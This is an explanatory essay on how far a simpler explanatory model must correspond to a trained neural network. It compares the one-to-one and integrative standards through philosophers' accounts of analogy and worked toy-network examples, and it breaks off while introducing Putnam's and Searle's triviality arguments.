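# Explaining a trained neural network by analogy: one-to-one correspondence or integrative understanding

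## What it takes to explain a trained network with a simpler model

An artificial neural network is a computer program that turns one list of numbers into another through a long series of small arithmetic steps. Such networks recognise images, predict how proteins fold and, in the form of large language models, write text and computer code. An automatic procedure adjusts the network's internal numbers until the outputs are good, so nobody writes down the method the finished network uses to produce them. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to recover that method by studying the internal causes of a network's behaviour.

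Explanations of a trained network usually describe it with something simpler: a short algorithm, a wiring diagram of a few components, a smaller network, or a psychological description such as "it plans ahead". Researchers offer this simpler model as an analogy, claiming that the network works like the model. They and the philosophers who study their work disagree about how similar the two must be before the analogy explains anything. How much anyone may conclude about the network from the model depends on the answer.

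### The parts of a network

A network consists of *layers* of *neurons*, simple units that each produce one number. A neuron takes the numbers from the layer before it, multiplies each by a *weight*, adds up the products (often with a fixed offset) and passes the sum through a simple function, commonly one that replaces negative numbers with zero. The result is the neuron's *activation*. After training, the weights stay fixed and only the activations change from input to input.

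Programmers decide much about a neural network before training it. *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability* (Kästner and Crook, 2024) lists the number of layers, the number of neurons in each, the function each neuron applies, the pattern of connections, the learning procedure and the measure of error to be reduced. The list does not include the weights, which start out random, as Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* describes. A large language model is trained to predict the next word of a text, trillions of times over. After each attempt, a separate algorithm adjusts the weights, which may number in the billions or even trillions, to make the right word slightly more likely. People therefore specify how networks learn but not what they learn, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) put it in their survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside*.

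The activations of one layer on one input are a list of numbers, which can be treated as the coordinates of a point. Two neurons give a point on a plane, and four thousand give a point in a four-thousand-dimensional space, called the *activation space*. A *direction* in that space gives each neuron a fixed weight. If two neurons have activations 3 and 1, and the direction weights them by 0.6 and 0.8, the point lies 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.6 units along it. Researchers started using directions because single neurons often respond to several unrelated things.

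A *feature* is a property of the input, such as the colour red or a positive tone, that a network is said to represent internally by a neuron or a direction. The literature also uses the word for the neuron or direction itself. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) attributes some of the field's misunderstandings to this double use, since finding out what a network represents and finding out which part of it does the representing require different research. Finding a direction does not settle which part does the representing. Researchers have found a direction along which they can push a language model towards or away from refusing a request, but Barez and colleagues caution that it may not be the only internal representation of refusal, or a complete one.

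A *circuit* is a subset of a network's parts and connections said to carry out one task. In one well-known case, the task is to identify the indirect object of a clause, and the parts are attention heads, which move information from one word's position to another's. Researchers commonly judge such a circuit by whether it recovers the network's performance on a set of test questions. This tests only the circuit's outputs, so its inner steps could still differ from the network's.

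### Changing one number and seeing what follows

To find out what an internal part contributes, researchers change its value and let the rest of the computation run. This is an *intervention*. A made-up network with two inputs, each 0 or 1, is enough to show the procedure. It has two inner neurons, *a* and *b*, and an output *y*:

*a* = max(0, *x*₁ + *x*₂)

*b* = max(0, *x*₁ + *x*₂ − 1)

*y* = *a* − 2*b*

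| Inputs | *a* | *b* | *y* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 or 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The output is 1 when exactly one input is on, and 0 otherwise. On the inputs 1, 1, neuron *a* is 2 and *b* is 1, so *y* is 0. If we run the network again on the same inputs but replace *b*'s value with 0 during the computation, and change nothing else, the output is 2 − 0 = 2, so *b* makes a difference on this input. The same intervention on the inputs 1, 0 changes nothing, because *b* is already 0.

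Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, describe the step as holding a value constant instead of letting its usual rule set it, so that nothing upstream can affect it. While *b* is held at 0, the inputs can affect the output only through *a*. The replacement value can be arbitrary or come from another run; the 0 above is the value of *b* when the inputs are 1, 0. Researchers do the same with language models by recording activations on one prompt and inserting them while the model processes another. They have used this technique to locate where a network stores certain facts.

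The experiment on *b* shows that *b* matters, but not what it does. Perhaps *b* detects that both inputs are on, or perhaps it measures how much their sum exceeds one. The two descriptions agree on all four possible inputs. They differ only on inputs the network never receives, such as 2, 0, where the sum exceeds one although only one input is on. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, treat this gap between causal relevance and causal role as a general weakness in how the field draws conclusions.

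The gap is wider in large networks because the rest of the network reacts to an intervention. When researchers switch off attention heads, later components can partly compensate, by an amount that varies with the input. Hu and colleagues compare this to the zebra finch. Silencing one region of its brain disrupts song immediately, yet birds with permanent damage to that region recover. They advise stating in advance which operation a part performs, and deriving from that what an intervention should change downstream and what it should leave unchanged.

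### Why full access is not yet an explanation

Geiger and colleagues open their paper with a thought experiment in which scientists can record a brain's activity during any task, in as much detail as they like, and alter that activity with unlimited precision. According to the many philosophers and cognitive scientists the paper cites, these scientists would still have a great deal of work to do before they could explain thought and behaviour.

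For artificial networks this is roughly the actual situation, limited only by the cost of computing. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, point out that this is odd compared with physics, where researchers observe the weather and look for equations that describe it. Interpretability researchers start with the equations and can repeat any experiment perfectly, but they still have to experiment to understand what the equations do.

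The full list of a network's weights can fairly be called a complete explanation, since anyone who has it can run the network on any input and under any intervention, but this gives only one answer at a time, and only after the run. Geiger and colleagues grant that if the aim were to explain one precisely defined behaviour of one artefact at one moment, it would be hard to improve on a causal account that let people control that behaviour. People seldom have that aim. They have seen a small sample of what a network does and want to know what it will do on other inputs or after further training, and often they can describe the task only vaguely. The rule "The output is 1 when exactly one input is on" covers every case for the toy network, but nobody can list the cases for a language model.

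An explanation therefore has to be shorter than the thing it explains, and people have to be able to reason with it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi give the example of a zip file, which compresses data without making it easier to understand. A shorter explanation will also leave things out. Barez and colleagues think it is unclear how much a human-readable account of a network discards, or how much the discarded part contributes to the network's behaviour. I think the dispute about correspondence starts here, because nobody would need to ask how a full copy relates to the original.

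### The network, the explanatory model and the claim that joins them

The word "model" is confusing here because it can mean either the trained network or the simpler thing used to explain it. AI engineers call a trained network a model, as in "language model", while philosophers of science use the word for a simplified stand-in, such as a scale model of a bridge. Ayonrinde and Jaburi use the engineers' meaning. Geiger and colleagues use "model" for the computation offered as an explanation and call the network the "system". Calling the trained system the *network* and the simpler thing the *explanatory model* helps avoid this confusion.

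The third part of any such explanation is a claim about how the other two relate. Its core is a *mapping*, a rule for which parts or states of the network correspond to which parts or states of the explanatory model. For example, a candidate model of the toy network checks whether at least one input is on and whether both are, then answers "yes" if the first holds and the second does not. In the mapping, a positive *a* corresponds to "at least one", *b* to "both", and *y* to the answer, with 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". The model and the network agree on all four inputs.

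Forcing "both" to be false in the explanatory model, again with the inputs 1, 1, makes it answer "yes". That should correspond to an output of 1, but the network's output was 2. The match fails if the mapping treats the output as an exact number, but the same network and model match if any positive output counts as "yes". Another explanatory model, which counts the inputs that are on and subtracts twice the surplus over one, also gives exactly 2, but it is hardly simpler than the network. Causal abstraction, the theory that makes such comparisons exact, requires agreement under every matched intervention.

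Some weaker claims concern only outputs. They support few conclusions about a network's internal workings, because two networks can produce the same outputs with different internal algorithms. Barez and colleagues raise this worry about the smaller, more readable networks that researchers now train as stand-ins, since a stand-in may contain features and circuits that the original lacks.

### Two standards for the relation

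The *one-to-one standard* requires each part and relation in the explanatory model to correspond to its own part or relation in the network. This is appealing because a part with no counterpart describes nothing in the network, and a prediction that relies on that part comes true only by luck. But the standard allows the network to have parts that the explanatory model omits, so meeting it does not rule out a hidden mechanism for, say, deception.

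Few people hold the strict view that a simpler model must correspond one-to-one with the network it explains. The philosopher David Chalmers comes close. As Geiger and colleagues summarise his view, a physical system must divide into parts whose causal relations are "isomorphic" to the transitions of a formal machine. But that is a condition for running a computation, and explaining a system may take more or less. Ayonrinde and Jaburi count an explanation as faithful to the extent that its intermediate values closely match the network's activations at each layer. This makes faithfulness a matter of degree, although they also argue that each network has a single ideal explanation to be matched. Even the researchers who seek a complete account of a network's workings propose to begin with loose measures of success and tighten them over time.

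The *integrative standard* accepts a partial or inexact account as long as it resembles the network in the respects that matter and fits with other accounts into an understanding of the whole. The name groups the views of several authors and isn't an official doctrine. Williams and colleagues reject the assumption that a network has one true division into parts. Biologists study ecosystems, organs and cells without asking which level is the real one, and a way of dividing up a network should likewise be judged by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention. (Someone could agree and still hold the one-to-one standard, since two explanatory models at different scales might each match the network part for part.) Kästner and Crook object instead that methods applied piecemeal, each to its own context, miss how a system works as a whole. They want an account of its entire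 functional organisation, which requires much more than a collection of useful partial views.

Defenders of one-to-one correspondence have to say what counts as a part, and defenders of integrative understanding have to say which similarities matter. Hu and colleagues would treat the choice between neurons, features, circuits and larger patterns of activity as a hypothesis to test, and regard these descriptions as compatible. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) objects to strict equivalence because it makes partial or imperfect explanations difficult to reason about. Barez and colleagues, in their survey, list whether to expect a unique correct description as an open problem.

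The London Underground map can meet one standard and fail the other. In 1931 Harry Beck designed the first schematic version, which replaced the real curves with straight lines and 45-degree angles. Its stations and connections match those in the city, but its distances and directions do not. A surveyed map meets the one-to-one standard, but Beck's diagram fails it unless its defender specifies that the diagram isn't meant to represent distance. The diagram meets the integrative standard for a passenger because it shows where to change trains, and a street map can supply the distances.

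Passengers, though, do read distances off the diagram. Guo (2010), in *Mind the Map*, studied how it affects the paths they choose. *Mind the Map!* addressed the same question, using London Underground data from 1998 to 2005 to compare the effects of map distance and actual distance. Holdsworth (2011), in *Harry Beck's Tube Map Causes Travel Confusion*, reported Guo's conclusion that the map's effect was almost twice that of actual travel time. People still take the train from Charing Cross to Embankment, although they could walk to the river in the time it takes to reach the platform. A street map would correct the mistake only for passengers who look at it as well as the diagram.

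## How analogies explain in science

Whenever scientists explain something unfamiliar by comparing it to something familiar, they risk assuming a similarity that doesn't exist, as passengers do when they read distances off the Underground diagram. Early in the twentieth century, the French physicist Pierre Duhem accepted analogies as aids to discovery but thought that a finished theory should do without them. The English physicist Norman Campbell disagreed, and thought that a theory without an analogy explained nothing.

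### Whether a theory needs its analogy

Duhem started out as "a convinced partisan of mechanism" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pierre Duhem*) but later argued against explanatory theories altogether. He preferred theories that provide a natural classification of the phenomena (Liston 2017, *Duhem*). According to *Duhem on Maxwell*, he hinted that British physicists confused the model with the theory, though he objected just as much to their vector algebra.

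James Clerk Maxwell's work on electricity, which Frigg recounts in *Models and Theories*, shows how much an analogy can help discovery. Michael Faraday had drawn lines to show the direction of the force around a charged body, but he had no formula for its strength. In 1855 Maxwell imagined the lines as thin tubes carrying an incompressible fluid. Such a fluid speeds up where its tube narrows, so Maxwell could use its speed to represent the strength of the force. He worked out the equations for the fluid and applied them to electricity, where they are now used without the fluid. Frigg compares such analogies to a ladder that people can throw away after climbing it.

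An analogy can supply a good research plan even when it is false in important respects. Ratti and Zuchowski call such analogies "generative" in *Can We Test AI Like We Test Drugs?*. Biologists who treated organisms as machines learned to study one part at a time, although an organism's parts depend on one another. Researchers who divide a network into circuits follow a similar plan, but useful results would not prove that the network consists of separable parts.

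Campbell argued from the fact that many theories can fit the same laws. He thought Joseph Fourier's theory of heat conduction stood out from the many alternatives only because of its analogy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) doubts that an analogy is essential and considers the weaker claim that a good one gives some reason to take a theory seriously.

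On Duhem's view, neither standard of correspondence matters, because the finished theory is tested against the evidence without the analogy. That works for Maxwell's equations. But if someone explains a network by an algorithm and then discards the algorithm, only the weights remain, so Campbell's view fits this kind of explanation better. He required the propositions of a theory to be analogous to known laws, but he did not require every part to have a counterpart, so his view leaves room for the integrative standard.

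### Similarities between two things and causes within each

In *Models and Analogies in Science* (1963, revised 1966), the philosopher Mary Hesse sorts the properties of two things being compared into three groups. The *positive analogy* contains the properties they are known to share, and the *negative analogy* contains those on which they are known to differ. The *neutral analogy* contains the properties not yet known to belong to either group.

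One of her examples is the comparison of a gas to billiard balls. On this model, a gas is a swarm of tiny balls that bounce off one another and off the walls of their container. Suppose a ball of mass *m* travels at speed *v* between two walls a distance *L* apart. Each time it bounces off a given wall its momentum changes by 2*mv*, and this happens every 2*L*/*v* seconds, so the average force on the wall is *mv*²/*L*. For *N* balls moving in all directions in a box of volume *V*, the pressure is

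*p* = *Nmv*² / 3*V*

where *v*² is now an average over all the balls. If the volume halves and the speeds stay the same, the pressure doubles, roughly as it does in a real gas at constant temperature.

| | Billiard balls | Gas |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | Move about and collide | Molecules move about and collide |
| Positive | Push on a wall when they bounce off it | Exerts pressure on its container |
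| Negative | Have colours and a shine | Molecules have neither |
| Negative | Lose a little speed at each collision | Molecules do not slow down on average |
| Neutral at first | Take up room themselves | Does the size of the molecules affect the pressure? |

*Horizontal relations* run across the table and are similarities and differences, such as those between a ball and a molecule. *Vertical relations* run down a column and are usually causal. For example, the balls' impacts cause the push on the wall. The comparison explains pressure because the same causal relation holds in both columns. Research happens in the neutral row, as Frigg points out, and the row's contents move as knowledge grows. In 1873 Johannes van der Waals corrected the gas equation to account for the space molecules take up, which moved the last row to the positive analogy.

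The same table works for the toy network with two inputs and the algorithm that answers "yes" if at least one input is on but not both.

| | Algorithm | Network |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | Checks whether at least one input is on | *a* is positive in exactly these cases |
| Positive | Checks whether both are on | *b* is positive in exactly these cases |
| Positive | Answers "yes" if the first check succeeds and the second fails | *y* is 1 in exactly these cases |
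| Negative | Each check has two possible results | *a* can be 0, 1 or 2 |
| Neutral at first | Would answer "yes" to the inputs 2, 0, since only one is on | What is *y*? |

A reader can work out the last row by hand. On the inputs 2, 0, neuron *a* is 2 and *b* is 1, so *y* is 0, and the row moves to the negative analogy. For a language model, the neutral analogy would be enormous because it would include every untried prompt. In Hesse's terms, matching answers establish only a horizontal similarity, and interventions test whether the vertical relations match.

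Hesse also distinguished two kinds of analogy. A *formal* analogy holds when two things fit the same abstract theory, even if they have nothing else in common. A pendulum and an oscillating electric circuit, for example, obey the same equation. A *material* analogy rests on shared properties other than a common theory. For example, people noticed that echoes resemble reflections long before they had detailed theories of sound and light.

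*Analogy in the natural sciences* (Bartha, 2015) lists three conditions that Hesse set for an acceptable argument from analogy. The two things must share some observable properties, the vertical relations (those between properties within each thing) must be causal, and the less familiar thing must not be known to lack any essential feature of the familiar one. The comparison of heat to a fluid failed the last condition once physicists found that heat, unlike a fluid, is not conserved.

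The demand for observable similarities has drawn the most criticism. It would exclude analogies in mathematics, and Norton, in *The Material Theory of Induction*, objects that it disparages the fruitful analogy between gravity and electrostatic force. Read strictly, it would also exclude many explanations of networks, since an algorithm on paper and a network have little observable in common except their answers. (The philosopher Mazviita Chirimuuta has nevertheless put Hesse's account to use for computational models of the brain.)

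Without that demand, Hesse's account favours the integrative standard. The balls' colours correspond to nothing in the gas, but this does no harm as long as nobody draws conclusions from them. A defender of the one-to-one standard would first remove the colours from the model. Physicists already do something like this. *Models in Science* observes that the balls they picture are fictitious, with infinitely smooth and elastic surfaces.

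### Matching whole systems of relations

The psychologist Dedre Gentner's structure-mapping theory, published in 1983, describes how people line up two situations, and it makes one-to-one correspondence part of the definition of a proper analogy. Each item in one situation pairs with at most one item in the other. If two relations match, the things they relate must match too, in the same roles. In *Analogy*, Gentner (2025) calls this second rule "parallel connectivity".

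The comparison of an atom to the solar system shows how the rules work. The sun pairs with the nucleus and the planets with the electrons. The sun attracts the planets and outweighs them, and together these facts cause the planets to revolve around it. The sun's heat and yellow colour are left out because they play no part in this system. Under Gentner's *systematicity principle*, relations joined by a higher-order relation, such as "causes", count for more than isolated matches. If part of the connected system has no counterpart in the atom yet, it becomes a *candidate inference*, a guess that still needs checking. One such guess, that electrons travel in planet-like orbits, turned out to be wrong.

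Gentner and Jeziorski (1993) found that researchers widely agree on one-to-one mappings of objects. They also report that adults judge analogies sounder when the two sides share a connected system of relations. This evidence concerns what people find convincing, which may differ from what is true. In a rival account, the psychologist Keith Holyoak defined analogy as similarity with respect to a goal, so what counts as a match depends partly on the purpose of the comparison.

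People are also poor at finding analogies that are good by the standards of structure-mapping. In an experiment that Gentner describes, participants had to make a persuasive case about a situation that resembled the plot of a popular film they had seen. When the situation matched the film both on the surface and in its underlying relations, 70 per cent of them used the film, compared with 30 per cent when only the relations matched. Experts do better in their own field, but the result is still a reason for caution about where explanatory models come from, since a researcher may think of an algorithm because it superficially resembles the network's behaviour.

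A well-connected match can also support a bad inference. In Achinstein's *Models, Analogies, and Theories* (1964), the relation "has the same colour as" among swans corresponds to "is congruent with" among line segments. Both relations have the same logical properties. For example, if A stands in the relation to B, and B to C, then A stands in it to C. Swans of the same colour often gather in groups, but it doesn't follow that congruent line segments do. The paper argues more generally that formal considerations matter less to analogies than many accounts had supposed.

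The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a case in which more shared structure makes an inference worse. Microbes live in frozen Antarctic lakes, so perhaps simple organisms live on Mars. Present-day Mars resembles Antarctica more than the Mars of 3.5 billion years ago did, because it is also freezing. But cold makes life less likely, and ancient Mars, which was warmer, probably had a better chance of supporting it. Under the systematicity criterion, the cold counts as one more match, whether it helps or hinders life.

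The philosopher Dirk Schlimm raises another objection. Structure-mapping suits cases with a few objects and many relations, like the solar system. Mathematics usually has a huge number of objects and only a few relations, so several pairings of the objects can fit the structure equally well. The objection also applies to large networks, which have millions of neurons that all do much the same thing. It would therefore be hard to pick out the right mapping from an algorithm to its neurons by systematicity alone.

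Of these accounts, Gentner's comes closest to the one-to-one standard, because it does not allow a mapping to pair one neuron with two steps of an algorithm. But this restriction applies only to the parts included in the mapping, and parts that do not fit can be left out. An analogy can therefore be both one-to-one and partial, which a supporter of the integrative standard could accept.

### One equation for two systems

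The philosopher Carl Hempel described a stricter kind of match in 1965. In a *nomic isomorphism*, the laws of two physical systems have the same mathematical form. Electric current and water are a simple case:

voltage difference = current × resistance

pressure difference = flow rate × a constant

The second law describes an ideal fluid in a pipe. Each quantity in one law corresponds to exactly one quantity in the other, so renaming the quantities turns any calculation about the wire into a calculation about the pipe.

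Engineers have used a less obvious match to study *torsion*, the twisting of a solid bar. They want to know the shear stress at each point of the bar's cross-section, because that is where the bar may fail. They can obtain it from a function φ whose slope at each point gives the stress. An ideal fluid that circulates in a vessel of the same cross-section, with the same amount of spin everywhere, has a function ψ whose slope gives its speed. The two functions obey

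∂²φ/∂*x*² + ∂²φ/∂*y*² = −2*G*θ

∂²ψ/∂*x*² + ∂²ψ/∂*y*² = −ω

where *G* is the stiffness of the material, θ the twist per unit length and ω the spin of the fluid. All three are constants, and both functions keep a constant value along the edge. The stress in the bar is therefore proportional to the speed of the fluid at the corresponding point. A small round obstacle doubles the speed of the fluid at its sides, so a small round hole in a twisted shaft doubles the stress beside it.

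This inference is stronger than most analogies allow, because the conclusion about the shaft follows deductively from the two equations, within the limits of the idealisation. Real fluids have friction, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns of many complications in practice. People also have to know the laws of both systems before they can tell that the laws match. Hempel concluded that such analogies are dispensable in a systematic explanation, which brings him close to Duhem. With a network, people have the exact equations from the start and still want something simpler, so knowing the laws does not make the explanatory model dispensable.

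Nomic isomorphism supports the one-to-one standard, but only for the quantities in the laws. The molecules of the fluid, for example, do not pair up with the atoms of the steel. Frigg points out that two systems can satisfy the same formal theory but contain different numbers of objects, so no one-to-one mapping between the objects exists. Anyone who demands an isomorphism between a network and an explanatory model therefore has to say whether it should hold between parts or only between quantities.

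### Which differences matter

Overall similarity is a poor guide, as the swans and the Martian cold show. The philosopher Paul Bartha's 2010 *articulation model* therefore starts from the vertical relations and sets two conditions. *Prior association* requires a clear connection, within the familiar case, between the known similarities and the property being inferred. *Potential for generalisation* requires that no known difference between the two cases breaks that connection.

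Bartha illustrates this with rectangles and boxes. Among rectangles with the same perimeter, the square has the largest area, which suggests that the cube may have the largest volume among boxes with the same surface area. To judge the analogy, we need to examine the proof for rectangles rather than count the many ways rectangles and boxes differ. In that proof, a fixed perimeter fixes the sum of the two side lengths, and the product of two positive numbers with a fixed sum is largest when they are equal.

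A similar proof works for boxes. If the sides are *x*, *y* and *z*, a fixed surface area fixes the sum of the three face areas *xy*, *yz* and *zx*. The product of these areas is (*xyz*)², the square of the volume. The step on which the proof depends still holds with the extra dimension, because three positive numbers with a fixed sum, like two, have their largest product when they are equal. So the cube does have the largest volume.

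The same method applies to the gas. The derivation of the pressure used the balls' mass, their speed and the fact that they rebound without losing speed. It did not use their colour, so a difference in colour is harmless. If the gas molecules slowed down at each collision, the pressure would fall, so that difference would be critical. For the toy network, the algorithm's argument depends on each input being either on or off. The argument still holds even though *a* has three possible values, but it fails if an input is 2.

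On this account, a difference can undermine an analogy for one question but not for another, which favours the integrative standard. The account also makes "the respects that matter" less vague, since they are the ones the reasoning depends on. Under Bartha's conditions, however, a critical difference counts against an analogy only if somebody knows about it, so ignorance of how a network works could make an explanation easier to accept. Meeting the conditions makes an analogy's conclusion worth investigating but does not show that it is probable.

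### Facts in place of a general rule

Norton thinks Bartha's philosophical account of analogy is the best developed but still on the wrong track. Simple rules for analogical inference allow bad arguments, so philosophers add conditions, but the longer rules still rely on intuitive judgment at crucial points. He expects philosophers to keep adding conditions without end because no general form separates good analogies from bad ones. Each good inference depends instead on a local fact about the things involved, which he calls the *fact of analogy*.

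Norton's example is Galileo's discovery of mountains on the moon. Through his telescope, Galileo saw points of light in the dark part of the moon, just ahead of the advancing edge of sunlight. They grew and then joined the bright part, as sunlit peaks on earth do at dawn. Some appeared more than a twentieth of the moon's diameter ahead of the edge, and from this distance he calculated a height of about four miles. Norton points out that a head turning in lantern light would have served as well as the earth, since the tip of the nose lights up before the rest. The inference works because straight rays of sunlight cast the moon's moving shadows.

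Scientists treat an important analogy as a factual claim and measure how well it holds. For example, physicists compare an atomic nucleus to a drop of liquid. Surface tension holds a drop together, so by analogy the energy of a nucleus should include a term proportional to its surface area, and therefore to *A*^(2/3), where *A* is its number of protons and neutrons. Electric repulsion between its *Z* protons pushes the nucleus apart. In this model, a nucleus splits when *Z*²/*A* reaches about 42.2. Uranium-238 has 92 protons, which gives 92²/238, or about 35.6, close enough to the limit that its fission is unsurprising.

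The physicists John Blatt and Victor Weisskopf listed the similarities and differences between a liquid drop and a nucleus, much as Hesse would have done. They then derived the model's predictions and compared them with experiment, rather than weighing the two lists against each other. The model predicted the limit for fission well but the nucleus's excited energy levels badly, so the analogy could be trusted for the first question but not the second.

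For the toy network, the fact of analogy would be that *b* is positive exactly when both inputs are on, and that *b* then cancels the effect of *a* on the output. The network's answers to all four ordinary inputs follow from this fact, and the algorithm is only a convenient way to state it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that Norton's approach offers little help when the shared fact is in doubt, as it usually is with a large network. Norton's answer would be to investigate further, which is easier with networks than with the moon because researchers can intervene on any part of a network. Hu and colleagues are in effect asking for the fact of analogy when they advise stating, before the test, which operation a part performs.

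Norton rejects any universal standard, so he cannot endorse one-to-one correspondence as a general requirement. His view fits the integrative standard better, because it holds that which similarities support a conclusion depends on the facts of each case. But it does not excuse a loose comparison, because the network must actually have whatever property the inference relies on.

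## The one-to-one standard and the triviality objection

Norton requires only that a network have the property on which an inference relies, whereas supporters of the one-to-one standard want the whole explanatory model to match the network, part for part and relation for relation. Mathematicians have exact terms for such matches, which British traffic lights can illustrate. The lights cycle through red, red and amber together, green, and amber.

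### Isomorphism and its looser relatives

An *isomorphism* is a one-to-one mapping between two structures that preserves all the relations considered. Suppose the only relation is "leads to", and a counter runs 0, 1, 2, 3 and back to 0. Pairing red with 0, red-and-amber with 1, green with 2 and amber with 3 gives an isomorphism between the traffic lights and the counter. Each state has exactly one partner, and one light leads to another exactly when the first light's partner leads to the second's.

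A *homomorphism* also preserves the relation, but it can be many-to-one. Suppose a simpler device alternates between "hold" and "change". If red and green both correspond to "hold", and the other two states to "change", the mapping is a homomorphism. Other groupings fail. For example, if red and red-and-amber correspond to "stop", and green and amber to "go", then "stop" sometimes leads to "stop", which cannot happen in a device that strictly alternates between the two.

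A *partial isomorphism* allows for incomplete knowledge. It matches the relations known to hold or fail and leaves open the rest, which are like Hesse's neutral analogy. Someone who has watched the lights only from red to green can match those two steps to the counter's first two without knowing what comes after green.

The toy network from earlier combines two of these. Each of the algorithm's two checks has its own neuron, so the parts correspond one to one. But the values 1 and 2 of neuron *a* both correspond to "yes", so its values correspond many to one. The one-to-one standard concerns parts and relations, so someone who holds it can accept this many-to-one matching of values.

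### Where the demand comes from

In 1962, the philosopher Max Black described *analogue models*, which reproduce the structure of one thing in a different medium. He required an isomorphism between the model and the thing it represents. One of his examples was a hydraulic model of an economy. The economist Bill Phillips had built such a machine, the MONIAC, in which water flowed through tubes and valves to represent flows of money.

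Machines like this belonged to cybernetics, the mid-century study of feedback and control in machines and living things. Their builders assumed that the machine and its target worked by the same feedback principles, so that turning a valve could reveal something about an economy. Black, who was more cautious, thought that only the features relevant to the user had to correspond, and that a model could suggest plausible hypotheses but not prove them.

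A digital computer is less constrained, because the same machine can simulate an economy or a storm. The machine itself doesn't determine whether its circuits, its instructions or the mathematical functions it computes should correspond to the target. Researchers who explain a network by an algorithm have the same problem, so they need to state the mapping themselves.

In *The Explanatory Force of Dynamical and Mathematical Models in Neuroscience* (2011), the philosophers David Kaplan and Carl Craver argue that a mathematical model in neuroscience explains a phenomenon, rather than redescribing it, only if the model's elements plausibly map onto elements of the mechanism. Under this *model-to-mechanism-mapping requirement*, the model's variables correspond to the mechanism's components, activities or organisation, and the mathematical dependencies between variables correspond to causal relations.

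One of their cases is the Haken-Kelso-Bunz model of how people coordinate their hands. People who wag their two index fingers in alternation, faster and faster, suddenly find the fingers moving in step. If φ is the difference in phase between the fingers, the model's equation is

dφ/d*t* = −*A* sin φ − 2*B* sin 2φ

When the fingers alternate, φ = π, or half a cycle. A small deviation from this value grows at the rate *A* − 4*B*, so alternation is stable only while *B*/*A* is above one quarter. In the model, this ratio falls as the fingers speed up, and when it drops below one quarter they switch to moving in phase. The equation predicts the switch well, but φ, *A* and *B* do not stand for any part of the brain or muscles, so under the mapping requirement it describes the switch without explaining it.

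Many philosophers find the one-to-one standard too strict. *Models and mechanisms in psychological explanation* argues that psychologists' models of capacities such as recognising and categorising objects can meet the standards for explanation without describing a mechanism.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi make a bolder claim about artificial networks. They argue that a network that generalises well already contains an implicit explanation of its behaviour, which researchers can extract. They defend this with the *no-miracles argument* from the philosophy of science, according to which the success of scientific theories would be a miracle if the theories were not approximately true. They apply it twice:

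- Networks predict new data remarkably well, so their internal representations probably correspond to things in the world.
- If a researcher's explanation predicts the network's activations at each layer, and the representations respond to interventions as they should, the explanation probably matches the network's own.

The second application is more convincing because researchers can check the intermediate steps. But neither application shows that a network has only one correct explanation, since a coarse account and a detailed one could both predict the activations. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that people can interpret a network only at a chosen level of precision. They also grant that some networks memorise answers or rely on a collection of faulty rules of thumb, so their implicit explanations would not be tidy algorithms.

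### An argument for the standard

Behind these positions is an argument with two premises:

1. An explanation of a network's behaviour must name the real causes of that behaviour.
2. The real causes are the network's parts and the relations between them.
3. Therefore the parts and relations of the explanatory model must correspond one to one to parts and relations of the network.

The first premise excludes mere correlations. In an example from Ayonrinde and Jaburi, ice cream sales are higher on days with more shark attacks. The attacks help predict sales but don't explain them, since hot weather may cause both.

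Some good explanations name no causes, though. For example, we can explain why no network without inner neurons can do the toy network's task, which is to give a positive output when exactly one of two inputs is on. Such a network's output would be *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + *c*, for some weights *w*₁ and *w*₂ and a fixed offset *c*. The outputs for 1, 0 and 0, 1 must both be positive, so their sum, *w*₁ + *w*₂ + 2*c*, must be positive. The outputs for 0, 0 and 1, 1 must be zero or less, so their sum must be too. But that sum is also *w*₁ + *w*₂ + 2*c*, so no choice of weights and offset can meet both requirements. This explains why every such network fails without describing what happens inside any of them. The first premise is therefore safer if limited to questions about how a particular network produces its outputs.

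The second premise depends on what counts as a part. *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (Rabiza 2024) applies the mechanists' approach to AI and lists neurons, layers, circuits and activation patterns as candidates. Rabiza thinks single neurons usually reveal too little about a network's overall behaviour, and recommends looking for robust patterns instead. If a pattern spread over thousands of neurons counts as a part, the second premise is easy to accept but rules out very little.

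The conclusion doesn't follow even if both premises are true. For example, the formula for the pressure of a gas has a single term for the average squared speed of all the molecules. That term represents a real cause of the pressure, although the formula has no separate term for each molecule.

Two elements of an explanation can also correspond to the same part of a network. Imagine a network with two inputs, one inner neuron that counts how many are on, and an output neuron that responds only to a count of one. Suppose we explain it with an algorithm that checks whether at least one input is on and whether both are. The first check corresponds to a positive count and the second to a count of two, so both describe something real, but they share a neuron. A defender of the one-to-one standard could reply that an algorithm with a single count would explain this network better. That may be right,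 but it is an argument about which explanation is better, and the premises support only the weaker conclusion that each element must correspond to something that makes a difference.

### Structure without causes

In 1927 Bertrand Russell argued that we learn from physics only about the structure of the physical world. The mathematician Max Newman objected the next year that, if so, we learn almost nothing from physics beyond how many things there are.

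In mathematics, any list of ordered pairs is a relation. The list "cup–spoon, spoon–coin, coin–key, key–cup" therefore makes a cup, a spoon, a coin and a key isomorphic to the traffic lights. Of the 65,536 possible lists for four objects, six form a single loop of this kind. Any four objects therefore stand in *some* relation with the structure of traffic lights, as Russell conceded.

A language model has so many neurons that almost any algorithm will share its structure with some relation between them. The claim that a network has the structure of an algorithm is therefore informative only when someone specifies the relation, such as "a change in this neuron changes that one". Kaplan and Craver avoid Newman's objection by requiring the dependencies to correspond to causal relations.

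### How a wall can run a program

The philosopher Hilary Putnam argued in 1988 that every ordinary physical system runs every *finite-state automaton* that takes no input. Such an automaton is a machine with a fixed list of states and a rule for which state follows which. John Searle similarly claimed that the wall behind him was running the word processor WordStar.
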